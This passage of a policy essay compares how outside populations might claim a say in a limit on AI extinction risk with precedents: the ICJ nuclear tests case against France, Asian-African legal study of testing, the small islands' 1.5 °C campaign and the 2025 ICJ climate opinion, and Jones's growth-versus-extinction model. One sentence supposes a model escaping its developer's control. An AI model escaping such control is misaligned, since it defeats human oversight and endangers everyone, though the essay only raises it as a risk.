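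The size of the risk to each person has the opposite effect. The sceptical forecasters put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. Even that is roughly 10 to 40 times the average person's risk of death from fission products, although an existential catastrophe could leave some survivors. If the sceptics are right, a person in Lagos has a stronger complaint about her own risk from AI than her grandparents had about global fallout, but her complaint would be weaker than theirs if the true probability were a thousand times lower.

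Fallout built up gradually, so governments could see it accumulating and stop testing, and the annual dose then fell. The ban came nine years after Bravo, too late for the people of Rongelap but early enough to prevent much further harm. AI risk can also build up over many releases, but a release that goes well leaves nothing to measure, and after extinction nobody could correct the mistake. This difference is the strongest reason to limit AI risk before there is any proof of harm, which governments did not do for the people exposed to fallout either.

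Fallout also supports the idea that people outside the states creating a danger have a special claim. Americans suffered from the Nevada tests too, and many had not agreed to them. But Congress could order an investigation on their behalf, and the National Cancer Institute then estimated thyroid doses for every county in the mainland United States and published a calculator for people to estimate their own risk. Britain and the United States both tested weapons in Kiribati, but Norwegian People's Aid reports that the two governments' studies of the health and environmental effects there are still secret.

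## Australia and New Zealand against France at the International Court of Justice

On 9 May 1973, Australia and New Zealand each asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, to stop France's nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France had tested there in six of the previous seven years, mainly at Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres from the Australian mainland. Australia argued, among other things, that it had the right to decide whether its people should be exposed to artificial radiation. People outside the few states developing AI might make a similar argument about its risks. The court never ruled on Australia's argument because it found that France had promised to stop the atmospheric tests. But the claims and the judges' objections to them suggest how a court might respond to a similar case about AI.

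### Claims with and without proof of damage

Australia and New Zealand brought parallel cases, and Australia's illustrates both. *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), an interim order of the International Court of Justice, sets out Australia's claims. Australia said that its people, like all others, had a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests by any country. It said that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty and took away its right to decide whether its people would be exposed to the radiation. It also complained that France interfered with ships and aircraft on the high seas and polluted the water.

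The claim about sovereignty contained several complaints that needed different evidence. The government had to establish how much radiation people received and what it did to them to show that fallout was harming Australians, but it only had to detect the fallout to show that it had entered the country without permission. Australia also complained about the violation of its right to decide, which it called its "decisional sovereignty", and this complaint didn't depend on injury either. A surgeon who operates without a patient's consent wrongs her even if the operation goes well, and Australia could similarly object to radiation that made nobody ill. It maintained that France had violated all the rights it listed, whether or not anyone could prove damage.

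Smoke and dust cross borders all the time, so a rule against any unwanted particle would prohibit many ordinary activities. Australia therefore distinguished between matter that escapes from a normal and natural use of a country's territory and matter that escapes from other uses, such as exploding a hydrogen bomb.

It also wasn't obvious that Australia could sue over a right it claimed to share with all peoples. Australia cited the court's statement in a 1970 case that states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole. If they do, any state might be able to enforce those obligations without showing that it had suffered a particular injury.

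### France's reply

France refused to take part. It told the court that in 1966 it had excluded disputes about national defence from the cases it would accept. Australia relied instead on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which both countries had joined.

France had answered the substance of the complaint in a diplomatic note that February. It pointed out that Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee had reported from 1967 to 1972 that fallout from the French tests was no danger to Australians' health. France argued that the tests broke no rule because they had caused no established damage. If Australia's complaint was that the fallout exceeded some permitted level, France said it could not see which rule set that level.

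The reply about health was weaker than it sounds, because even small doses could cause some deaths if the no-threshold assumption is right. In May 1973, Australian and French scientists met and agreed on how much fallout had landed in Australia, but disagreed about the biological risk. By then, Australia's new Labor government had dissolved the advisory committee and asked the Australian Academy of Science for a report, so the government could be suspected of wanting a different answer.

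France had a stronger argument about the missing standard. No treaty it had joined limited how much radiation one country could send to another. The same problem applies to ε, since a frontier state could fairly ask which rule sets the highest permitted probability of catastrophe. But without such a rule, the state creating the danger chooses the limit for everyone else, which was Australia's complaint. Even proof that the doses were low would not have shown that France was entitled to choose them.

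### An order France ignored and a promise it kept

On 22 June 1973, the court ruled by 8 votes to 6 that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory until the case was over. It said that the information before it, including reports by UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, did not exclude the possibility that fallout would cause Australia irreparable damage. It did not find that the tests had harmed anyone. The order protected only the right that Australia claimed concerning the deposit of fallout on its territory. The court saw no need for interim protection of the right shared with all peoples or of the rights at sea.

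France held another series of tests that summer and one more in 1974. Four judges who later dissented counted 12 tests in all. Australia called the testing "a clear and deliberate breach" of the order, but the court had no way to stop it. In January 1974, France withdrew from the 1928 treaty, and Britain did the same a month later. Judge Gros of France concluded that pressing a case on unwilling states had made them less willing to accept the court at all.

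France stopped testing in the atmosphere when it no longer needed to. On 8 June 1974, the French president's office announced that France would be ready to test underground after that summer's series, and on 25 July the president said that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In September, Australia's attorney-general told the Senate that Australia still had no legal protection if France changed its mind.

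The International Court of Justice disagreed, holding in December 1974 that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. The French president had spoken for France and to the whole world, so France was now legally obliged to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. Since the court thought Australia had only wanted the tests to end, it decided by 9 votes to 6 that there was nothing left to rule on.

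The four dissenters replied that Australia had also asked for a declaration that the tests were illegal, and that a promise about 1975 could not settle whether the tests of 1973 and 1974 had been lawful. A declaration might also have helped Australia claim compensation later, which matters because radiation damage can take years to appear. Because France had left the treaty, Australia could not bring the case again. The dissenters seem right about this.

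France's promise was also narrow. The court had said that either country could come back if the basis of its judgment was affected, and New Zealand tried in 1995, when France announced new underground tests in the Pacific. The court refused to reopen the case, by 12 votes to 3, because the 1974 judgment had concerned atmospheric tests. A public promise by a frontier state's president to keep AI risk below some ε might likewise bind the state, whereas a company's promise would not. But if the president's promise covered only the release of dangerous models, a developer could still run them internally, and a model that escaped the developer's control could do as much damage as one that was released.

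### Australia's own part in nuclear testing

Judge Gros had voted to end the case, but he thought there had never been a legal dispute to decide. He noted that for about ten years Australia had told France it regretted the tests without calling them illegal. It changed its position in January 1973, shortly after Labor won an election on a programme that opposed nuclear weapons. Australia had also supported other countries' tests. When the Trusteeship Council discussed the damage in the Marshall Islands in 1954, Australia's delegate would not side with those who objected to the tests in principle. In 1962, Australia's external affairs minister said that if the United States thought atmospheric tests necessary for the security of the free world, it must be free to hold them.

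Australia had even supplied land for British nuclear tests. Britain exploded its first nuclear weapon in October 1952 in the Montebello Islands, off Australia's north-west coast. Australian forces helped prepare the test, and the prime minister, Robert Menzies, praised it as proof of the Commonwealth's scientific progress. More British tests followed in the South Australian desert, including four at Maralinga in 1956. A minister and several members of parliament went to watch one of them, and the acting prime minister said that the fallout could not endanger anyone's health. Gros concluded that France could not be acting unlawfully by doing what Australia had called good when its allies did it.

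Australia answered that people had since learned more about fallout, and that it had opposed all atmospheric tests from 1963. Gros was not persuaded, because the UN's radiation committee had existed since 1955, before the Maralinga tests. He has a good case that the Australian government was inconsistent, but this weakens Australia's claim to speak for a universal rule much more than it weakens the complaint of the people under the fallout. Fiji, which asked to join the case, was a British colony when Australia helped Britain with its tests, and its people had not approved them.

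Most Australians had not consented to the British tests either. A royal commission led by James McClelland reported in 1985 that Menzies had agreed to the first test without consulting his cabinet, and that officials had done too little to protect Aboriginal people around Maralinga. Many Aboriginal Australians could not vote in federal elections until 1962, so they had no say in choosing the government that agreed on their behalf. When voters elected a party opposed to nuclear weapons, Gros treated the result as irrelevant, since a state remains bound by its earlier conduct. That may be sound law, but it is a poor account of consent, because a patient who accepts one operation can refuse the next. A refusal from the people at risk should count for more than their former government's approval.

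Australia was therefore claiming a right to decide that belonged to the state, and such a right protects people only as well as their state represents them. It did nothing for the people of French Polynesia, who lived much nearer to Mururoa than any Australian did, because only states can bring cases to the court and their state was France. Citizens of a testing state did not necessarily get help from their own courts either. Gros mentions that Linus Pauling and others sued in the United States to stop American tests in the Pacific, and that judges turned them away in 1958 and 1960.

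A frontier state could use Gros's argument today against a government that had hosted data centres for American developers, bought their models and praised their progress, and later complained about the danger. The argument would be weaker against Nigeria, which has done less to build frontier AI. Gros also objected to singling out one contributor to a worldwide accumulation of fallout. A new AI developer would similarly object that its model added little to the risk that existing companies had already created.

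### Whether any rule forbade the tests

France had not signed the 1963 treaty, so Australia needed a rule of customary international law, which consists of practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them. Judge Petrén, who like Gros voted to end the case, found no such rule. Several states had tested bombs in the atmosphere, and China had recently exploded a very powerful one. The 1963 treaty allowed its members to withdraw, which suggested to him that they did not think custom already prohibited the tests. Many countries had received fallout, but he saw no sign that they had generally protested to the testing states that this was illegal. He took the UN General Assembly's resolutions against testing as a sign of strong opinion, not as law.

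Australia could point out that about 106 states had joined the treaty. Petrén thought it more important to ask whether states that could test but had not were holding back because they believed the law required it. This is a sensible way to identify a custom, since a country that cannot build a bomb shows nothing about the law by not testing one. But it gives the states that could create the danger most of the influence over the rule. Applied to AI, this test would give almost no weight to the restraint of more than a hundred countries without frontier developers, and a single Chinese or American release could show that no rule existed.

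Petrén expected the law to change, and he compared the environment with human rights. Before the Second World War, one state generally could not take another to court for mistreating its own citizens, however badly. Afterwards, such mistreatment became a matter of international law. He saw the ban on atmospheric tests as an urgent political task that governments had not yet finished.

Ignacio-Pinto (1973), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto*, objected that international law made states responsible only after the fact, an objection that matters even more for AI. He was a judge from Dahomey, now Benin, who strongly opposed all nuclear tests and agreed that Australia was running a considerable risk. But he held that a state could do as it liked within its own territory and owed reparation if it clearly damaged another, and that apprehension or anxiety could not override France's sovereignty,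 which was equal to Australia's. He warned that if the court forbade "any risk-producing activity" on a state's own soil, every state could intervene in the affairs of every other before anything had gone wrong.

He was right that a rule against all risk would be unworkable, since it would stop states from building dams or chemical plants near a border. But reparation cannot remedy human extinction. A narrower rule, limited to risks of enormous and irreparable harm, would address much of his concern without leaving the worst risk unregulated.

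### The Asian-African study of nuclear tests

Asian and African lawyers had been working on the legality of peacetime nuclear tests for years before Australia went to court. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, now AALCO, took up the question in 1960 at India's request. Its secretariat wrote in a background study that, before nuclear weapons, no single nation had been able to alter the global environment in a way that clearly harmed others. The secretariat asked whether lawyers could extend existing principles to cover this or would have to write new ones.

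The committee adopted its conclusions unanimously in Cairo in 1964. It found that every above-ground test caused or could cause widespread damage and was therefore an international wrong. A state that tested on its own territory could be abusing its rights, that is, using a legal right in a way that injures others without adequate justification. It would also be absolutely liable for the damage, so victims would not have to prove that the state had been careless. The committee lacked evidence of the effects of underground tests, so it gave no opinion on them, and India exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974.

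The members had disagreed over the draft report. According to AALCO's *Comments of Delegations and Member States on the Draft Report*, India thought compensation was no solution because it comes only after the event. India wanted the report to discuss court orders to stop tests, and predicted that a request for one would probably succeed at the International Court of Justice. Eleven years later the court granted Australia an interim order, but France did not comply with it.

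Thailand accepted that testing states had to pay for damage, but thought that nobody could bring a claim without proving some. It asked how anyone would otherwise know which state had been injured, or how much it should receive. Japan, whose fishermen had already suffered from Castle Bravo, also wanted the claimant to prove damage, but suggested that the law should come to treat hereditary effects as actual damage once science showed them to be highly probable. Thailand's questions are easier to answer if the claimant wants the activity to stop rather than money, because a court can order that without dividing compensation among billions of people.

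Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, worried about the argument that nuclear tests were justified as self-defence. It said lawyers could have rejected this argument outright before the first test, when no state had a tested weapon to fear. Once some states had tested, another might sincerely believe it needed its own tests to catch up. The final conclusions do not address this problem, which is a serious one for AI. The United States and China can each say that it must continue because the other will. This favours agreeing on limits before either side has a dangerous system that its rival feels compelled to match.

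### What a state could argue about AI

A state challenging a dangerous AI release could reuse much of Australia's argument. It could claim a right, shared with all peoples, not to face a risk of extinction from any country's AI. Petrén's objection would probably defeat that claim today, since the states that build frontier AI have not accepted any such rule. The state could also ask for an interim order on the ground that nobody can exclude irreparable damage, in this case extinction. But its evidence would be expert forecasts that differ by a factor of more than a hundred, whereas the judges in 1973 had 15 years of reports by a UN committee and fallout that both sides could measure.

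"Decisional sovereignty" fits AI best. An American company that releases a dangerous model decides for every country whether its people will bear the risk. Nigeria cannot refuse that risk on behalf of its citizens, even if the model later proves safe, so the claim needs no proof of injury. It also matches the complaint about domination. The claim would support a request for information as well as a request to halt the release. In 1973 Australia complained that France would not tell it the dates of the tests or the expected size of the explosions. A government today could ask for advance notice of a release and for the developer's evidence that the model is safe.

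Even this claim depended on fallout. Australia argued that it lost its right to decide because radioactive material landed on its territory without its consent, and the court's interim order covered only that material. AI has no equivalent. An American model's answers reach Nigeria over the internet, but Nigerians request them, their government could block them, and blocking them would leave the country just as exposed to a global catastrophe. If an AI system broke into Nigerian computers, Nigeria could complain of a real intrusion, but a court could settle that complaint without considering the risk of extinction.

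The claimant would therefore have to establish that a state can wrong another merely by allowing a grave risk to arise on its own territory, which Ignacio-Pinto denied. The claimant would also need a court able to hear the case, and neither the United States nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction. Australia could test its rain and milk for fallout after each explosion and return to court before the next one, but with AI, nothing comparable crosses the border before the catastrophe itself.

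## Greenhouse gas emissions and the 1.5 °C limit

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, almost every government agreed to keep global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. Small island states had campaigned for the lower limit for years, while larger emitters preferred 2 °C. Unlike Australia, which never got a ruling on French fallout, the island states got their number into a treaty. Their campaign is probably the closest precedent for outside populations that want a say in ε, but it is only partly encouraging, because the world is about to pass 1.5 °C.

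### Emitters and islanders

China and the United States, the two main states developing frontier AI, are also the two largest emitters of carbon dioxide. China emitted about 32% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 and the United States about 13%, according to the Global Carbon Project, a research group that compiles national figures. Since 1850, the United States has emitted about 24% and China 15%. Small island states, with roughly 65 million people in total, account for less than 1% over either period.

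Past emissions matter because much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), 58% of humanity's emissions up to 2019 occurred before 1990, when few developing countries had much industry.

Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, stands on average about two metres above the sea. In 2017, Hurricane Maria cost the Caribbean island of Dominica more than twice its annual economic output. Some heavy emitters are also vulnerable. Trinidad and Tobago, an island state that exports gas, has some of the highest emissions per person in the world, and many Americans and Chinese live on low coasts. But islanders' vulnerability still gives them a stronger special claim over climate change than anyone has over extinction, which would kill everyone.

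### Who should pay

The *polluter pays* principle makes those who caused the damage pay for it. The philosopher Henry Shue's version, in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999), holds that a party that has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should take on extra burdens until it has made up for that advantage. The usual objections are that early industrialists did not know they were changing the climate, and that they are dead. Shue replies that asking a country to pay for its damage is not a punishment, so the country need not have known about the harm, and that people alive today still enjoy the wealth industrialisation produced.

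Simon Caney, in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), takes the objections more seriously. He also doubts the *beneficiary pays* principle, under which people owe something because they gained from emissions, even if they emitted little themselves. Most people alive today would never have existed without industrialisation, because it changed who met whom and had children. This makes it hard to say that industrialisation made them better off than they would otherwise have been.

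Caney therefore fills the gaps with *ability to pay*, the principle that those with the most money should contribute the most, whoever caused the problem. In later work he says that people whose wealth came from unjust activities should pay first. Shue also accepts ability to pay, but adds that nobody should have to contribute if that would leave them without enough for a decent life.

The polluter pays principle fits AI better than climate change. Frontier developers still exist, and they cannot plead ignorance because the heads of several of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. Under this principle, they would pay for safety research, outside testing and defences in the countries they endanger. Under the beneficiary pays principle, investors and heavy users would also contribute, including some outside the frontier states. Caney's objection to that principle has little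 force here because the people who gain from AI already exist. Under the ability to pay principle, Norway would contribute more than Nigeria, although neither builds frontier models.

A poor farmer in Nigeria would bear little of the cost under any of these principles. But the principles only cover how to divide the cost, not how much danger is acceptable. Even if the large emitters paid for every sea wall in Tuvalu, its people could still object to a limit of 2 °C.

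### How 1.5 °C got into the Paris Agreement

In 2008, the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating group, commissioned research from a German climate institute on whether to ask for a stricter limit than 2 °C, according to Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target*. Tuvalu concluded from the research that 2 °C would be disastrous and decided to support a limit "well below" 1.5 °C, so the 1.5 °C limit that the islanders eventually won was a compromise.

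At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, Tuvalu, other island states and African countries called for a warming limit of 1.5 °C. China and India did not support it. By one account, Chinese delegates wanted the number removed from the text in the final hours, and President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives asked, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The conference adopted 2 °C but promised to consider 1.5 °C. A year later in Cancún, governments agreed to review whether 2 °C was strict enough.

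The UN climate body's 2013–2015 review brought together more than 70 experts and government delegates. Delegates asked about 260 questions, and the UNFCCC published the results in its *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). One of the experts, Chris Field, told them that science alone could not determine how much warming was dangerous. The delegates would have to decide what impacts to avoid, in what kind of future world, with what probability and for whom. Anyone who sets a catastrophic-risk specification for AI faces much the same choices.

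Jason Lowe, another of the experts, suggested combining limits, such as a 50% chance of staying below 2 °C and a 90% chance of staying below 4 °C. The Paris Agreement gives no probabilities. The UNFCCC report gives a carbon budget with a better than 66% chance of staying below 2 °C, which still allows up to a one in three chance of exceeding it. A government could therefore accept the islanders' limit and still take a large risk of exceeding it.

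The experts concluded that warming of up to 2 °C should not be assumed safe. They called 2 °C a "defence line" and recommended staying as far below it as possible. They admitted that the science on 1.5 °C was weaker, and that limiting warming to that level would cost more and depend more on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Their advice was precautionary because they could not rule out abrupt changes between the two temperatures.

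Governments met in Bonn in June 2015 to discuss the report. Saudi Arabia led the opposition, with support from China and India (Yeo, 2015, *Is the 1.5C global warming goal politically possible?*). The Saudis raised procedural points, including the legal status of paper and digital documents, but about half of their economy depended on oil and gas. India and China worried that a tighter limit would hold back poorer countries. India is badly exposed to heat and floods, so exposure to a danger doesn't guarantee support for the strictest limit. Some outside countries might similarly oppose a low ε if they thought it would delay medicines or keep them from building their own AI.

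Delegates at the Bonn meeting agreed on almost nothing. Christiana Figueres, the head of the UN's climate body, thought countries would find it very difficult to commit to a specific temperature in Paris. One of the report's co-authors advised supporters of 1.5 °C not to push too hard, in case they lost the target forever.

As the Paris conference opened, vulnerable countries broke with the major blocs and challenged the United States, China and Europe to accept a 1.5 °C limit, according to BusinessGreen's *Paris climate talks*. By the final week, 106 countries supported it, more than half of those present. Article 2 of the agreement committed governments to "pursuing efforts" towards 1.5 °C. In *1.5 To Stay Alive?*, Benjamin and Thomas (2019) credit the goal's inclusion to the long campaign by AOSIS and, above all, to the expert review.

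In 2014, the Marshall Islands founded a coalition of countries that wanted a stronger Paris Agreement. Sixty years earlier, the Marshallese could only petition the UN to stop American nuclear tests on their islands. By 2015 they had an independent state and took part in climate negotiations that worked by consensus, so the large emitters needed them at least not to object. There is no equivalent negotiation that sets a limit on AI risk.

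### What the half degree is worth, and where warming stands

The Paris conference asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, to examine the lower limit. *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (2018) found that coral reefs would decline by a further 70% to 90% at 1.5 °C and by more than 99% at 2 °C. Sea levels would rise about 10 centimetres less by 2100 at the lower limit, exposing up to 10 million fewer people to the resulting risks. These findings supported the islanders' case for the lower limit, which they had secured at Paris three years earlier.

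The same report found that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to keep to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, but they have risen instead. In 2024, the average temperature was about 1.55 °C above the pre-industrial level. The limit refers to an average over about 20 years, so one hot year doesn't break it, but long-term warming is now about 1.4 °C. In September 2026, the UN Environment Programme reported that the world could no longer avoid exceeding 1.5 °C, at least temporarily.

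The Paris Agreement makes each country write its own emissions plan, and nobody can penalize a country for a weak one. The Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* called the 1.5 °C limit "palpable progress" but noted that the rest of the agreement's text did not support it. After the 2025 climate conference, small island states blamed the approaching overshoot on "the actions of bigger countries", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Small islands continue to eye 1.5 temperature goal* (2025). The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

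The 1.5 °C limit has probably still done some good. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheap solar panels and batteries explain part of the improvement, and nobody can say how much of it would have happened under a 2 °C goal. The limit's clearest effect has been in court, where it gave judges a standard that governments had accepted.

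### From Trail Smelter to the world's climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted down a valley and damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. The tribunal awarded damages and capped the sulphur the smelter could emit each hour, so numerical limits that protect people across a border have existed since at least 1941.

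The ruling is the origin of the *no-harm rule*, the duty of states to take due care that activities under their control do not cause significant harm to other states. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. In 1996 it said that the duty to respect the environment also covers areas outside any country, such as the high seas. In 2010 it said that states must use all the means at their disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.

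The rule requires *due diligence*, which concerns a state's conduct more than the result. A state that does nothing may break the rule even before any harm occurs, but it has not broken the rule if harm follows despite every reasonable effort. Reasonable effort depends on scientific knowledge, international standards and the state's own means, and can include assessing risks beforehand and warning the countries exposed.

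It was unclear whether the rule applied to climate change, since every country emits greenhouse gases and no single source is to blame. A group of law students from Pacific islands proposed asking the court. Vanuatu took up their idea, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly requested an advisory opinion, which states the law but, unlike a judgment, is not binding.

### The advisory opinion of July 2025

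The judges held unanimously that the duty to prevent harm covers the climate, and rejected some states' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another. They called the standard of due diligence "stringent". The duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, and it becomes more demanding as the harm becomes more likely or more serious. Judge Ignacio-Pinto had taken a much narrower view in 1973, that a state was responsible only after the damage had occurred. The court's reasoning might also extend to an unlikely but enormous harm from AI.

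In 1973 France objected that no rule set a permitted level of nuclear fallout. For climate change there is now a number, 1.5 °C of warming. The court observed that governments had resolved to pursue this limit in decisions after the Paris Agreement, beginning in Glasgow in 2021, and it concluded that 1.5 °C had become the agreement's primary temperature goal. Each country's climate plan must represent its "highest possible ambition", and all the plans together must be capable of meeting the goal. The IISD's *ICJ Sets Legal Benchmark for Climate Action* notes that the opinion doesn't treat 1.5 °C as safe. Many small islands would face much more coastal flooding even at that level, according to The Conversation's *How COP28 failed the world's small islands*.

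The court also accepted a version of Australia's argument about fallout, finding that states owe the duty to protect the climate to all other states. Any state can therefore demand that another stop breaking it, but only an injured state can claim reparation for itself. The duty also exists in customary law, so leaving the Paris Agreement does not end it. A country outside the treaty has to show that its policies meet the customary standard.

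Some states argued that nobody could trace a particular loss to a particular country, while others wanted the court to presume the causal link. The court accepted neither view. A state can break the law whether or not anyone proves damage, but a claim for reparation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the loss. If a storm flooded Tuvalu, its government would have to show that climate change contributed to the flood, and then how much of the damage a particular state's wrongful conduct had caused. Science can often establish the first link, but the second is harder to prove. Foster (2025) sees the opinion as offering a way to prove causation, but no state has yet used it to win an award.

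The responsible state would then have to restore what it had damaged, for example by rebuilding infrastructure, or pay compensation if restoration was impossible. If the exact loss was uncertain, a court could exceptionally award a lump sum. The wrongful act is a failure to meet a legal obligation, not the emissions themselves, and many of the emissions came before the science was clear or the obligation existed. The United States would therefore not automatically owe 24% of the world's climate damage. The court also declined to adopt the polluter pays principle between states, because the climate treaties do not contain it. It relied instead on the treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which is based on both a country's past emissions and its present means.

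### A vote, a court case and an underfunded fund

In February 2026, Vanuatu introduced a draft UN resolution demanding full climate compensation (PINA, *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation*, 2026). The United States campaigned against it and pressed Vanuatu to withdraw it. On 20 May, after several proposed amendments, the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to adopt a resolution backing the ICJ's climate opinion. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against it (allAfrica, *General Assembly Backs Historic World Court Climate Crisis Ruling*, 2026). The vote had no immediate practical effect, and in November Vanuatu was still urging governments to let the opinion guide that month's climate conference (PINA, *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31*, 2026).

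National courts have moved faster. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that a Dutch court cited the opinion when it ruled that the government had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. Bonaire's residents could turn to the court because they live under Dutch rule. Tuvaluans have no such connection with the United States or China, although the sea threatens them just as much.

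Islanders have also sought money without having to prove fault. In 2022, governments agreed to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which helps developing countries with harm from climate change that they could not avoid. The World Bank hosts the fund, and developing countries hold 14 of the 26 seats on its board. Contributions are voluntary. Rich countries had insisted in Paris that the agreement's article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability or compensation, so countries can contribute to the fund without admitting fault.

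By late 2025, governments had pledged about $800 million to the fund and paid in roughly half. Its first call for proposals offered $250 million, in grants of $5 million to $20 million. One widely cited estimate puts the climate losses of developing countries at $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030, so all the pledges would cover less than 0.3% of one year's losses. The United States had pledged $17.5 million, about 2% of the total, and gave up its seat on the board in 2025. Islanders can apply to the fund for help and have a large share of the votes on how to spend its money, but the emitters still decide how much money it receives.

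### How far the comparison with AI holds

Emissions come from billions of people who drive, heat their homes and grow food, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier AI, so a limit on AI should be easier to agree on and police. The best climate-related evidence for this is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Few companies made these chemicals, and DuPont alone produced about a quarter of the world's supply. But DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, just as the nuclear powers could move their tests underground after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. AI companies have no safer product that would give them everything they hope to get from more powerful models.

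Because catastrophic AI risk comes from few sources, each source matters more. A country that secretly burns extra coal makes the world slightly warmer, but a single developer that ignores a limit on AI could cause the whole catastrophe. An agreement covering 95% of frontier AI might therefore leave much of the danger in place, even though the same coverage of emissions would be a major success. And because the United States and China could make the most important AI agreement between themselves, they have less need to bargain with Vanuatu or Nigeria than they had in the Paris climate negotiations.

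Climate change also leaves time for correction. If the world passes 1.5 °C, governments can still cut emissions and perhaps lower the temperature again by removing carbon dioxide, although some losses, such as extinct species, will be permanent. A treaty with Australia lets up to 280 Tuvaluans move there each year, and more than four in five Tuvaluans entered the first ballot, in 2025. An AI catastrophe might leave people no chance to correct the mistake and nowhere to move, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to compensate.

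Measurement may be the hardest part of the islanders' success to repeat. Independent observers can check whether the world has passed 1.5 °C, and scientists can calculate how much each country has emitted. AI risk leaves no such record, so if frontier states agreed to a strict ε and then exceeded it, outsiders might never find out. The agreement itself would therefore need to give outsiders access to the developers' evidence. The islanders didn't need such a provision because, once they had won the 1.5 °C limit, they could rely on public temperature records to show how badly governments were keeping to it.

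## How much catastrophic risk people would accept, and for what benefit

People outside the United States and China could gain a great deal from AI, whereas small islands gain little from the emissions that threaten them. If AI led to cures for common diseases, a risk limit strict enough to prevent such AI would mean more deaths in Nigeria as well as in Ohio. Nigerians might therefore want a looser limit than their advocates assume. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much risk such benefits would justify, and pollsters have started asking the public.

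### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his deliberately simple model, while the AI runs, each person's yearly consumption grows at a rate g, and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximize expected utility. Utility u(c) measures how good life is for someone who consumes c, and Jones sets the utility of death at zero.

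Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society should then run it until v reaches 10. The value of life rises with wealth because richer people have more to lose by dying and get less out of each extra dollar.

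How quickly it rises depends on the utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln(c) if γ = 1

The constant ū sets the value of being alive, and the curvature γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, utility rises without limit as consumption grows, though more and more slowly. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however much people consume.

The answer depends heavily on γ. With γ at 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never switch the AI on at either value of γ, because 2% times 6 is more than 10%. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the model can show what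 the answer depends on but can't tell us how long to run the AI.

In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth taking for three benefits.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
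|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Doubling life expectancy to 200 years justifies far more, so the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medical advances. Extra money is worth less as people get richer, but in this model an extra year of life keeps its value, so longer lives can directly offset a chance of early death.

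Caring more about future generations pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples. He explains this with a simpler case: if the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve that. Anyone who doubts that gains to some people can make up for the deaths of others will doubt this result too. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people disagree.

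### What a poorer person has to gain

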